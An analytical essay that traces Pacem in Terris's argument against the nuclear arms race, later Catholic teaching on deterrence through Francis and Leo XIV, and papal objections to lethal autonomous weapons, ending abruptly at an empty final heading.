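# Pacem in Terris and the Holy See's position on AI weapons

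## What did Pacem in Terris say about the nuclear arms race?

*Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth") is an encyclical, a papal letter that ranks among the most authoritative forms of a pope's ordinary teaching. Pope John XXIII issued it on 11 April 1963. In it, he called for an end to the nuclear arms race and a ban on nuclear weapons, and argued that a balance of arms could never bring lasting peace. This put him at odds with the usual defence of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable.

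John wrote as head of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which conducts diplomacy and signs treaties in its own name. Its diplomats now deal with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. Pacem in Terris, written in 1963, predates these systems by decades and concerns Cold War weapons.

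### The missile crisis and the letter

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October. L'Osservatore Romano (2022), the Vatican's newspaper, dates the crisis from 16 to 28 October. On Vatican Radio on 25 October, John XXIII (1962) begged all governments not to stay deaf to humanity's cry for peace. He urged them to keep talking and said it was wise to accept negotiations at every level and at any time.

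Curran (2004), a Catholic moral theologian, repeats in *The Teaching and Methodology of Pacem in Terris* a story about the appeal that Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, told afterwards. Kennedy telephoned Cousins, who was at a meeting with Russian scientists, and asked him to contact the pope, as the one outsider both sides might listen to. Public papal praise for peacemakers would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, something to use against his own hard-liners. *Pravda* then ran the appeal on its front page. Curran concludes that the pope played a significant part, among other factors. The front-page coverage suggests that Moscow found the appeal useful, but it does not show that the appeal changed Khrushchev's mind, and the story depends heavily on one participant's memory.

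The encyclical grew out of the same days. *Inaugural Lecture* (Steinfels, 2003) reports that John's secretary dated its origin to 25 October, and that John had inoperable cancer by the time it appeared. Pietro Pavan, an Italian priest who wrote on social ethics, did most of the drafting. John addressed the letter to "all men of good will" as well as to Catholics, which no pope had done before in an encyclical. To suit this wider audience, he argued mainly from natural law, a moral order that in Catholic thought anyone can discover by reason, whether or not they accept Christian revelation.

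### How the arms race feeds itself

Pacem in Terris discusses armaments in paragraphs 109 to 119, in the part of the letter on relations between states. John XXIII first objects that the richer countries devote vast intellectual and material resources to weapons, which burdens their own people and leaves poorer countries without help they need (109). This objection is about justice and applies even if the weapons are never used.

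Pacem in Terris says that governments explain their arms buildup by the common belief that peace under modern conditions requires an equal balance of armaments. So when one country builds up, others feel pressed to do the same, and when one acquires atomic weapons, others consider themselves justified in making weapons of equal destructive force (110).

Suppose two states, A and B, hold 100 warheads each, and each wants only to match the other. If both could count the other's arsenal exactly, they could stop there. Neither can, so each adds a tenth to the number it sees, for safety. A goes to 110, B to 121, A to 133, and B to 146. A now has a third more warheads than it started with and B nearly half more, though neither sought superiority. The safety margin is an addition to John's argument, which requires only that one state increase its arsenal first. But it shows why a rule of equality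 can drive both arsenals upward.

John says people therefore live in constant fear, and with good reason (111). He finds it hard to believe that anyone would dare take responsibility for starting such a war, but says it could begin through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance". He also warns that continued nuclear testing could endanger various forms of life on earth.

In the same paragraph he concedes that the weapons do act as a deterrent. His point is that deterrence gives a government a reason not to start a war, but it doesn't protect against a war that nobody decided to start. He does not say whether a state may keep such a deterrent while disarmament is pending, and later popes and bishops had to take up that question.

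### The conditions in paragraph 112

In Pacem in Terris, John XXIII calls for an end to the arms race. He says all parties must reduce their arms at the same time, ban nuclear weapons, and reach a general agreement on disarmament with effective mutual control. Each of these measures addresses a different difficulty.

John wrote that the parties must reduce their stockpiles "all round and simultaneously", and Curran rightly takes this to mean that John was not asking any country to disarm alone. A has 133 warheads and B has 146. If A goes back to 100 by itself, the gap between them grows from 13 to 46 and, under its rule of equality, A must build again. A government that foresees this will never begin cutting. If both give up 20 a year in step, the gap stays at 13 and neither is more exposed than before.

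Balanced cuts are not enough because two countries with small arsenals would still try to match each other, whereas a ban would leave them no warheads to match. With 20 warheads each, A and B could still start a war by accident, and the first new warhead on either side would restart the arms race.

Disarmament also gives each state more to gain by cheating. Five hidden warheads hardly matter when both states have 100, but they give one state a monopoly when both are supposed to have none. So the closer the two come to zero, the more each needs to be able to check the other, which is the purpose of mutual control. The agreement also has to be general, because a third state that stayed out and kept its weapons would give A and B a new rival to match.

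*Pacem in Terris* gives no details about the control and mentions no verification scheme, inspectors or penalties. In the official Latin, John XXIII (1963) uses the word *cautio*, which means a guarantee or security and is broader than inspection. Grammatically, the phrase "with mutual and effective *cautio*" applies to the general agreement on disarmament, not to the ban on nuclear weapons, which has its own clause. This distinction matters little because the general agreement would presumably include the ban.

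### Why trust and not equal arms

John XXIII asks for control, but in paragraph 113 he treats trust, not control, as the foundation. True peace, he writes, cannot consist in an equal supply of weapons "but only in mutual trust". He says that unless disarmament is complete and reaches "men's very souls", it will be impossible to halt the arms race, reduce armaments or, which he calls the main thing, abolish them.

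Equal arsenals do not remove the motive for arming. Two states with 100 warheads each would still attack, or expect an attack, if the numbers became unequal, so every new technology and doubtful intelligence report raises the question of whether the balance still holds. An agreement between them lasts only as long as both trust the warhead count.

The Latin word for "trust" here is *fides*, which covers keeping faith as well as having it, so trust in this sense is partly a record of kept promises. In paragraph 118 John puts it next to sincerity in negotiation and the faithful observance of obligations, and asks leaders to look for some point of agreement from which treaties can start. He offers three grounds for pursuing the goal: reason requires it, everyone longs for it, and it would benefit individuals, families and whole nations (114 to 116). Then he begs rulers to spare no effort and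 promises to pray for them.

John returns to the theme in paragraphs 126 to 129, under the heading "Signs of the Times". He says more and more people think that states should settle disputes by negotiation, mainly because modern weapons terrify them. Yet the "law of fear" still rules among nations and makes them spend enormous sums on arms. They say that they want only to deter aggression, and John sees no reason to disbelieve them. So the same fear that makes people want negotiations also keeps states arming, because even governments that sincerely want only to deter aggression can frighten each other.

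Paragraphs 113 and 128 both use the Latin phrase *suprema lex* ("supreme law"), a link that is lost in the English translation. In 113, the supreme law that keeps the peace today has to be replaced. In 128, peoples are subject to fear "as to a supreme law". John thus proposes to replace one law with another. He hopes that contact and negotiation will bring nations to see what they have in common, until love instead of fear governs their relations (129).

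### Does paragraph 127 reject all war?

The most disputed sentence in the letter comes between the two remarks about fear. The first English version, which the Vatican had authorised, made John sound like a pacifist, but later versions did not.

| Official Latin | First English version | *The Pope Speaks* (journal) | Version that Curran quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *alienum est a ratione* | "hardly possible to imagine" | "no longer makes sense" | "contrary to reason" |
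| *aptum* | left out | "a fit instrument" | "a suitable way" |
| *ad violata iura sarcienda* | "an instrument of justice" | "to repair the violation of justice" | "to restore rights which have been violated" |

The last row matters most. Kane (1999), in *John XXIII and Just Cause for Modern War*, points out that *sarcire* means to mend or repair. Catholic tradition recognised three just causes for war: to avenge a past offence, to take back stolen property, and to repel an attack in progress. War to mend violated rights belongs with the first two. On this reading, John rules out war over a wrong that is already complete but still allows self-defence. Kane adds that a pope who meant to abandon all his predecessors' teaching on self-defence would surely have argued for the change, and John does not. He also repeatedly quotes Pius XII, who allowed defensive war.

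The translator of the first English version may well have worked from an Italian text, although the usual account, which Curran gives, is that the version simply mistranslated the Latin. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Il cinquantesimo anniversario della Pacem in terris* quotes an early Italian draft that already called it "almost impossible to think" that war could serve as an instrument of justice in the atomic age. That is very close to the first English wording, so at least one of the drafters began with the broader idea. The official Latin is narrower, but it remains the authoritative text.

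Even on this narrower reading, the sentence does not endorse defensive war. Paul Ramsey (1966), in *The Vatican Council on Modern War*, reads it much as Kane does, but notes that John "could not bring himself to say anything expressly" about the defensive use of modern weapons. This account seems the fairest. The sentence rejects war as a way to redress violated rights, and the letter does not address self-defence.

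### A public authority for the world

If states may no longer go to war to right a wrong, someone else must right it, and John XXIII takes this up in the fourth part of the letter. He argues that because rulers are legal equals, none of them has enough authority to secure the good of all, particularly the world's security and peace, however often they meet and however sincere they are (134). He concludes that worldwide problems need a public authority with worldwide reach, so the moral order itself demands one (137).

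He sets limits on this authority. Nations must establish it by consent, because an authority imposed by powerful nations would serve their interests, or at least be suspected of doing so, and would lose its effect (138). It must protect the rights of persons (139). It must also follow the principle of subsidiarity, under which a higher body does only what lower ones cannot, and it may not take over the functions of individual states (140 and 141). John regarded the United Nations as a beginning and hoped that it would grow into the task. The new authority is the obvious candidate to run the controls described in paragraph 112, but he never says that it would.

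Steinfels, an American Catholic writer, finds the argument brief and deductive. It shows the need for such an authority and the problems it would face, but resolves neither. The authority would need both legitimacy and power, and in 2003, the year of the Iraq war, he thought the United Nations had the legitimacy and the United States had the power. Curran, more bluntly, thinks powerful states will never give up sovereignty and the day John hoped for will not come on this earth.

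Ramsey, a Protestant ethicist at Princeton, argued from the gap that until a world authority exists that can remove threats, it will sometimes be just for a nation to use force first. His conclusion conflicts with paragraph 127. John's two positions depend on each other, because the fewer grounds states have for war, the more they need a court or a police force, and in 1963 they had little of either.

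### Reception, 1963 to 1965

The letter reached far more readers than encyclicals usually do. According to MercatorNet's *'Pacem in terris', 60 years later* (2023), the *New York Times* put it on the front page, printed all 15,000 words, and ran an editorial that praised the text but called it naïve. The Jesuit magazine *America* surveyed the European press that May, in a piece that Reidy (2013) republished. London's *Sunday Times* welcomed the letter as an act of leadership and *Le Monde* found it realistic, but the Roman daily *Il Tempo* criticized it as an "encyclical of enthusiasms".

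The Boston Pilot reports that the encyclical was also well received in the Soviet Union. Paragraphs 158 to 160 may be part of the reason. There, John distinguishes a false philosophy from the political movements that grew out of it, and allows that meetings which once seemed useless might now be productive. Curran reads these lines as a call for a thaw in the Cold War. They also matter for disarmament, since an agreement under paragraph 112 would have to include governments whose beliefs the Church had condemned.

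On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. John had called testing a danger four months earlier, but the three governments had been negotiating over testing since 1958, so the timing is not evidence that the encyclical influenced them.

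In February 1965 some 2,200 scholars, clergy, politicians and peace activists met in New York to discuss Pacem in Terris. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a liberal research institute in California, organised the conference, which opened at the United Nations. The center's head, Robert Hutchins, asked whether people had applauded the encyclical because it was "so general as to be meaningless", but he did not think so.

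### The realist criticism

The theologian Paul Tillich, who had fled Nazi Germany, spoke the next morning. According to Time's *A Limit to Hope*, he warned that in some situations only war can defend human dignity, and complained that John had not dealt with the problem of resisting those who violate it. Steinfels, who was in the audience at 23, remembers the response as perfunctory.

Reinhold Niebuhr, the leading American exponent of "Christian realism", had already made the broader objection in May 1963. According to Steinfels, he welcomed what John wrote about rights but found the spirit of the letter "Pelagian, rather than an Augustinian". Pelagius, an early fifth-century monk, thought people could do right by their own free will; his opponent Augustine thought sin had damaged the will too deeply for that. Applied to A and B, the objection is that John expects two rivals to become trustworthy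 because reason requires it. Niebuhr thought the letter would serve statesmen better "as a prod rather than as a guide".

At the conference, Ramsey made a different complaint, aimed at John's admirers. In *Peace, Politics, and Theology*, an exchange with the psychiatrist Jerome Frank in a Dominican journal, Ramsey said John had made peace depend on truth, justice, charity and freedom, which are exactly what the world disagrees about. He argued that nobody could therefore cite John for the view that peace was within reach while that disagreement lasted. Frank drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear danger, arguing that nuclear weapons had made war the supreme evil and that people had to find other ways of fighting for their beliefs.

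Curran later restated Niebuhr's point but overstated it slightly by claiming that the letter never mentions sin. In paragraph 169, John calls men's sins the source of "discord, misery and inequality", but this comes in the closing prayer, and sin plays no part in his argument about weapons. He also quotes Augustine's remark that kingdoms without justice are only bands of robbers (92), which suggests that he did not have a rosy view of states.

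Curran himself makes the better reply to the realists, citing paragraph 112. John does not rely on goodwill there. He insists that everyone disarm at the same time and under mutual control, which are terms for states that expect to be cheated. This answers the charge that he was naive about how disarmament should proceed. It is a weaker defense of paragraph 113, where he holds that the process cannot even stop the arms race unless it also changes minds. Rivals who do not trust each other can begin only if trust can grow out of years of inspected and faithfully kept agreements, rather than having to exist from the start. Paragraph 118 suggests that it can, though John never spells out the sequence.

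## How did Catholic teaching on nuclear deterrence change after 1963?

John XXIII did not say whether a state may keep its nuclear weapons while it waits for others to disarm. In 1965 the world's bishops declined to judge deterrence. In 1982 John Paul II tolerated it on conditions, and in 2017 Francis condemned the very possession of nuclear weapons.

### The council leaves deterrence unjudged

The bishops at the Second Vatican Council, held in Rome from 1962 to 1965, judged nuclear war by just war theory, a set of rules that Catholic thinkers have developed since Augustine and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. *Nuclear Deterrence* (Nebel and Reichberg, 2015) explains that the theory covers both the decision to go to war and conduct in the fighting. A state needs a just cause to go to war, above all defence against an unjustified attack. Even when the cause is just, its soldiers may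 not aim at people who take no part in the war (discrimination), and the harm they do must not outweigh the military gain (proportionality).

The council set out its teaching on war in *Gaudium et Spes*, which the Holy See (1965) issued on 7 December. The bishops addressed self-defence, which John had not. They wrote that governments have a right to "legitimate defense" once peaceful means run out, as long as no international authority is strong enough to keep the peace (79). They also condemned "any act of war aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities" and their people as a crime against God and man (80).

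Because of the word "aimed", the sentence condemns a strike meant to destroy Moscow or New York but does not obviously cover a strike on a warship far out at sea. In *The Nuclear Question*, Archbishop Francis Chullikatt (2011), then the Holy See's envoy to the UN, called the sentence a condemnation of any use of nuclear weapons, which goes further than what the bishops wrote.

The bishops noted, without endorsing the view, that many people thought stockpiling weapons was the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort". Whether or not that view was correct, the bishops wrote, the arms race is "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity" and an intolerable burden on the poor (81). They wanted states to disarm by agreement, at an equal pace and with workable safeguards, and did not ask any state to disarm alone. These are John's terms from paragraph 112 of his encyclical, which the council cites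 in a footnote.

### John Paul II's conditional tolerance

In June 1982, John Paul II wrote in a message to a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" in the conditions of the time, "certainly not as an end in itself but as a step" towards progressive disarmament (*Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, 1982).

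Nearly every phrase limits the permission. It applies to the conditions of 1982 and to an arsenal that matches the other side's, not one built for superiority. It also depends on whether the policy is moving toward disarmament, so two governments with identical arsenals could be judged differently if only one was negotiating seriously. John Paul immediately added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, because it always carried "the real danger of explosion".

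He also doubted that a balance would last. He quoted Paul VI, who had told the UN in 1978 that each adversary seeks "a certain margin of superiority" for fear of being left at a disadvantage. This is the safety margin that drove the arms race between A and B.

John Paul seems to have tolerated deterrence because he saw nothing ready to replace it. He wrote that the world authority John had called for in *Pacem in Terris* did not exist, which left negotiation as "the only realistic response to the threat of war". In 1980 he also told UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, that the claim that nuclear arms had prevented a major war was "probably true", but he asked whether it would always be so.

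### The American bishops' tests

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops applied this teaching to their own country's arsenal and gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance." A deterrent could exist only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out plans to fight and "prevail" in a long nuclear war. Governments could seek a sufficient deterrent but not nuclear superiority. The bishops also wanted to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

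The bishops opposed missiles that were easy to hit but could destroy the other side's missiles, because such weapons are useful mainly to whoever fires first. They also urged NATO to adopt a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, while building up other defences. They said that specific judgments like these did not bind Catholics in conscience.

The bishops held that nobody may ever intend to kill the innocent, even as part of a strategy to prevent nuclear war (178). US officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops had learned that the American target plan listed 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone, and officials agreed that a large nuclear exchange limited to military targets might kill almost as many people as direct attacks on cities. The bishops replied that only "a perverted political policy or moral casuistry" could excuse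 killing a million people because they lived near a target.

This leaves the bishops' position unstable. Nuclear weapons deter an adversary only if it believes they might be used. The bishops were deeply sceptical that any use could be moral, and they forbade the intention to use the weapons indiscriminately, yet they accepted that the United States could keep them. The officials had told the bishops that they were prepared to retaliate massively, although possession alone may be frightening enough to deter without any intention to fire.

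Some of the bishops' colleagues objected that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and that governments might use even conditional acceptance of it to justify building more weapons. The conference recorded both objections and acknowledged their force.

### From tolerance to condemnation

After the Cold War, the Holy See itself began to complain that deterrence was not leading to disarmament. Chullikatt quotes its delegation telling the UN in 1997 that nuclear weapons "cannot be justified" and "deserve condemnation". According to the Berkley Center's *Clear Moral Guidance Toward Nuclear Abolition*, the 75 U.S. Catholic bishops who belonged to the peace movement Pax Christi USA condemned US deterrence policy in 1998 because it had not met one of the conditions set in 1983, progress towards disarmament.

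The Holy See made the same point in 2005 at a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states promise to negotiate disarmament and other states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It said that it had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure and that deterrence was now driving the development of newer arms. A year later, Benedict XVI called reliance on nuclear arms for security "not only baneful but also completely fallacious".

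In December 2014 the Holy See sent a paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, to a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The paper affirmed "the immorality of their possession" as well as of their use. The Arms Control Association's *Vatican Revises Stance on Deterrence* reports that Archbishop Silvano Tomasi said at the same conference that reliance on deterrence had "created a less secure world".

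The Holy See then accepted a legal ban on nuclear weapons. The Holy See Press Office's *Signing and ratification by the Holy See, also on behalf of Vatican* (2017) reports that Archbishop Paul Gallagher signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on 20 September 2017 and handed over the ratification the same day. The treaty prohibits possession as well as use. *Holy See*, a profile by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), lists the Holy See as tied for first to ratify. The treaty has been in force since 22 January 2021, but it does not yet bind any nuclear-armed state because none has joined.

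Seven weeks after the signing, Francis (2017) said in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* that the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" were to be "firmly condemned". He quoted John's warning from paragraph 113 about "men's very souls". At Hiroshima two years later, Francis (2019) called possession "immoral" in *Meeting for Peace*. He cited *Pacem in Terris* there too, but for its teaching on truth, justice, charity and freedom and on respect between unequal peoples, not for its paragraphs on weapons.

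The Catholic Church's Catechism, its official summary of doctrine, had used milder language, saying that deterrence "gives rise to strong moral reservations".

### Does stalled disarmament make possession wrong?

Nebel and Reichberg report that the Holy See's Vienna paper presented the change as more apparent than substantive, because it applied old teaching to new facts. John Paul II had accepted deterrence as a step towards disarmament, the paper argued, but the nuclear powers then treated it as permanent, so the reason for accepting it no longer held.

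The Jesuit magazine America noted in its coverage of the Vienna conference that the United States and Russia had substantially reduced their stockpiles. Chullikatt acknowledged in 2011 that the major powers had made cuts, though he said 20,000 weapons still existed. He objected that governments were modernising the weapons they kept and using deterrence to justify doing so. His objection is fair, because John Paul's condition concerned the direction of policy as well as the number of warheads.

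Even if disarmament has stalled, the argument only justifies withdrawing a permission, which a government would presumably regain if it began to disarm in earnest. If governments A and B, with 133 and 146 warheads, each gave up 20 a year, both would still possess nuclear weapons for more than six years. John XXIII's plan of simultaneous cuts requires this continued possession. If possession is wrong in itself, both governments do wrong the whole time they carry out the plan the Church recommends. The condemnation makes better sense if it applies to keeping the weapons as a lasting policy.

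The Church needs a further argument to condemn possession regardless of the state of negotiations. Reichberg's essay in *Nuclear Deterrence* offers the argument that deterrence cannot be judged separately from the use it threatens, so objections to using the weapons also apply to the threat. In 2017, Francis gave other grounds, citing the humanitarian and environmental effects of any use, the risk of accidental detonation, and the "mentality of fear" that the weapons serve. He mentioned the continuing arms race but did not base his condemnation on a broken condition.

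Most of these grounds already existed in 1982, when John Paul tolerated deterrence despite knowing about the danger of an explosion. Francis could point to newer dangers, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear technology to more states, and these may justify a harsher judgment of the risk. Still, he went beyond enforcing John Paul's condition by reaching a different moral conclusion about much the same danger, a change that the diplomats' explanation understates.

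### The case for keeping deterrence

Defenders of deterrence first cite the fact, noted by Nebel and Reichberg, that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although up to nine countries have possessed them. Nebel and Reichberg set out the further argument that abolition would replace a system that seems to work with an uncertain one, because people will never forget how to build the weapons. On this argument, a state that rebuilt them first or had hidden its warheads would gain a monopoly. The American bishops also recognised that a balance of forces can protect the independence of smaller nations.

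Some Catholics have defended deterrence in the Church's own moral terms. In Crisis Magazine's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, from about the time of the bishops' letter, the American Catholic writer Michael Novak treated the prevention of nuclear war as the moral principle and the choice of means as a matter of prudential judgment. In response to the charge that the weapons rob the poor, he estimated that the United States had spent less than $400 billion on them since 1945, and they took nine per cent of its military budget in 1983. Novak had the better argument on cost, and the bishops themselves conceded that giving up nuclear threats might mean paying for more troops and conventional weapons.

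The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot show that deterrence is safe enough to rely on indefinitely. If the chance of nuclear war were one per cent a year, the world would still have about an even chance of getting through seventy years without one. Defenders of deterrence can reply that abolition has risks of its own, and neither side can measure the risks well.

The Church's stronger reply is that good ends, such as defending one's country, cannot justify weapons that kill indiscriminately. The American bishops made this argument, which does not depend on probabilities. Because 60 of the targets are in Moscow, it is hard to believe a defender who answers that the deterrent threatens only military targets.

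More recently, the Holy See has also denied that deterrence works. John XXIII had conceded that it does, and John Paul had thought it probable. In a 2024 statement at the UN, the Holy See Mission called belief in the deterrent value of weapons "illusory". It offered no evidence for this, though the moral objection to deterrence does not depend on whether it works.

### Leo XIV and the dispute over just war

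Leo XIV also rejects deterrence in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, presented on 25 May 2026. The encyclical is mainly about AI, but he also discusses the TPNW and the "erroneous belief" in deterrence (194), as well as armed equilibrium (204), the kind of balance John Paul had been willing to tolerate for a time. According to the American bishops' summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), Leo attributes a "new arms race" to "relational poverty", which leads to the use of force, and to political and economic interests opposed to peace.

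The greater dispute is over paragraph 192, where Leo writes that just war theory "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is "now outdated", though "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". The subject was already topical because the Trump administration had recently used the theory to justify the conflict in the Middle East, as USCCB's *Encyclical* (2026) reports.

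Press accounts differ on how much Pope Leo changed Catholic teaching when he called just war theory "outdated". Arab News' *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic ‘permission slip’ for conflicts* described the statement as a disavowal of the theory. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo calls just war theory 'outdated' in new encyclical* (2026) said only that it "suggests" Catholics should move past their reliance on the theory. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* reported no radical shift.

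Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, said after the presentation that "one cannot talk about just war", though he upheld the right to self-defence. Pope Francis had expressed a similar view in 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that "wars are not just, but only peace is just". The theologian Anna Rowlands, however, said that Leo "doesn't completely repudiate" just-war teaching, according to *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war*.

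Rowlands's reading fits the sentence better. If states keep a right to defend themselves, someone still has to decide what counts as an attack, how much force is needed to repel it, and whom soldiers may target. Just war theory exists to answer those questions. Leo can reject the theory's use as an excuse for war and still need its limits on defence. This position is close to Kane's reading of paragraph 127 of *Pacem in Terris*, but the resemblance does not show that Leo took the idea from John.

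Self-defence in the strictest sense rarely justifies nuclear retaliation. A government that fires back after losing its cities cannot save them, so its strike is only revenge unless it prevents further attacks.

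## What have the popes taught about AI weapons, and what do they take from Pacem in Terris?

Francis and Leo XIV have objected that a machine can neither judge whether to kill nor answer for having killed. They have also objected that AI weapons make war easier to start and push rival states to arm against each other. John XXIII had described this kind of arms race in *Pacem in Terris*. He did not discuss machines that decide to kill, since in 1963 people still decided whether to launch missiles.

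### Francis's message for 2024

*Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023) is a message about AI for the World Day of Peace, which the pope marks with a statement every 1 January. Much of it concerns civilian matters such as mortgages, hiring, surveillance and schooling. Section 6 is about weapons.

He begins there by arguing that remote control has weakened people's sense of how much devastation weapons cause and of who is responsible for using them, which leads to a "cold and detached approach" to war. This complaint applies even to a drone that a human pilot flies from another continent without any AI.

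Francis then turns to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They "can never be morally responsible subjects", he writes, because moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms and nobody can program it into a machine. He concludes that weapons need "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". He does not ask for a ban here. Oversight would not remove the coldness he has just described, since an officer who approves strikes on a screen may be as far from the victims as the drone pilot.

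He also warns that terrorists, or people who want to destabilise legitimate governments, could obtain sophisticated weapons. Human oversight does not protect against this, because the people overseeing the weapons would be the ones misusing them.

In section 8 Francis urges states to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". International organisations would help states reach agreements and coordinate their enforcement. He wants the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, with the poor and powerless having a voice in drafting them. The treaty would cover AI in general, presumably including weapons, but it would not be a disarmament treaty.

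### From oversight to a ban

Six months later, on 14 June 2024, Francis went further in an address to the summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. He called on governments to reconsider the development of LAWS and to prohibit their use, beginning with greater human control. He said that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being", a sentence that the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) repeats. He also distinguished choosing from deciding, saying that a machine can choose among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference, but that only human beings decide.

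In January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI, with Francis's approval. The note accepts that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and security. But it objects that autonomous weapons make war "more viable", which works against the principle that war must be a last resort in self-defence and could set off "a destabilizing arms race" (99).

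The departments repeat Francis's case against LAWS (100), then turn to some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten whole regions or even humanity's survival. They think this danger "demands serious attention" (101) but find the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing (102). They end by calling for a clear stand against technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity, and for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" of AI in armaments (103). They seem to leave room for some military AI, since scrutiny would be pointless if all of it were forbidden.

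### What Magnifica Humanitas requires

Leo XIV took up both objections in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which gives them more authority than they had in a message, a speech or a departmental note. He discusses AI weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, quotes much of paragraph 198 and replies to it. In that paragraph, Leo writes that AI speeds up conflict and makes it more impersonal, lowers the threshold for violence, turns "defense into threat prediction" and reduces victims to data. He adds that it will accustom people to the idea that violence is inevitable "and needs only to be optimized".

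The remark about prediction bears on the narrow right of self-defence that Leo upholds (192). A government that bombs its neighbour because software forecasts an attack acts before anyone has attacked it. Better forecasts would increase the temptation to strike first, because officials would trust them more.

Leo then forbids anyone to leave "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. The words "otherwise irreversible" extend the ban beyond killing, presumably to acts such as an automated cyberattack that permanently wrecks a city's water supply. He adds that an algorithm cannot make a war morally acceptable.

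In paragraph 200 he sets three requirements, which the USCCB, the American bishops' conference, summarises:

- A human being must always be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility.
- Lethal force must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control", and nobody may delegate it to an automated process.
- The world must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

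Each requirement is needed even if states meet the others. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon and accepts the blame for whatever it does is accountable, but has still delegated the killing. Two states whose officers personally approve every strike have kept control of lethal force, but they may still race each other to build faster and more numerous weapons, and only the shared framework addresses that race.

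### What Leo meant by "disarming" AI

In his address of 25 May, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admitted the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. He had heard troubling accounts of weapons that hardly anyone could govern effectively, but also of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or jobs.

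He uses "disarm" to mean freeing AI "from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", so the term could apply to a hospital's software as much as to a drone's.

Leo compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He said that every great technical power can affect people's lives and so needs moral discernment and public control. The comparison is loose, because nuclear disarmament aims to eliminate warheads, whereas Leo wants to keep AI and put it at the service of all, "like nuclear energy". AI as a whole thus corresponds to nuclear technology, including reactors, and autonomous weapons are the closest equivalent of warheads.

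In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Maryann Cusimano Love reads the encyclical as a rallying cry to citizens, AI builders and governments not to leave the decisions to a technological elite. Her reading also fits the address, in which Leo proposes no treaty, inspections or timetable. The framework in paragraph 200 is much closer to disarmament in the diplomatic sense.

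### Why a machine may not decide to kill

According to the argument from moral agency, killing even in legitimate defence requires someone to judge whether this person, here and now, is a permissible target, and someone to answer for that judgement afterwards. The popes hold that a machine can do neither. The Vatican departments write that "only the human person can be morally responsible" (111), and they quote the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

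Better engineering would not answer this objection, because it is not about malfunctions. The departments add in a footnote that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", meaning it would perform the functions of a mind without having one.

Many people will not accept that premise. Someone who thinks moral judgement is a kind of information processing may agree with Francis about today's machines but expect him to be wrong about later ones. The argument about accountability depends less on one's view of minds, because it is hard to see what it would mean to put a missile on trial. But a government can reply that it will try the commander, as it would for any other weapon. The case for a ban then rests only on the argument about moral judgement.

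*Pacem in Terris* contains a premise of this argument but not the argument itself. John XXIII begins from the principle that every human being is a person with intelligence and free will, and therefore has rights and duties (9). He draws conclusions from it about politics, work and relations between states, but does not discuss what kind of being may decide to kill.

### Rivalry and the ease of starting a war

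The argument from rivalry doesn't depend on a theory of the mind, so it is easier to make to governments that do not share the Church's view of the person. Part of it has a clear precedent in Pacem in Terris. The Vatican departments warn of a destabilising arms race, and Leo asks for a framework to curb one. Both are worried about the cycle John described in paragraph 110, in which states build weapons because other states have them.

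The claim that AI weapons make war easier to start reverses John's reasoning in one respect. John conceded that fear of nuclear weapons can keep a government from starting a war. The popes worry that autonomous weapons may leave an attacker with too little fear of starting one, because a government that risks machines instead of its own soldiers has less to lose and fewer deaths to explain to its public.

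John's warning about accidental war (111) is a closer match. If AI speeds up conflict, as Leo writes, officials have less time to find out that an alarm was false.

One objection to the departments' appeal to last resort is that it does not show every use of autonomous weapons to be wrong. Governments still have a duty to treat war as a last resort, even if a weapon tempts them to neglect it. A country that was under attack and had exhausted negotiation could defend itself with autonomous weapons without violating that principle. The temptation is a good reason to limit the weapons by treaty, but the popes need the argument from moral agency to show that each use is wrong.

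### What the later texts cite

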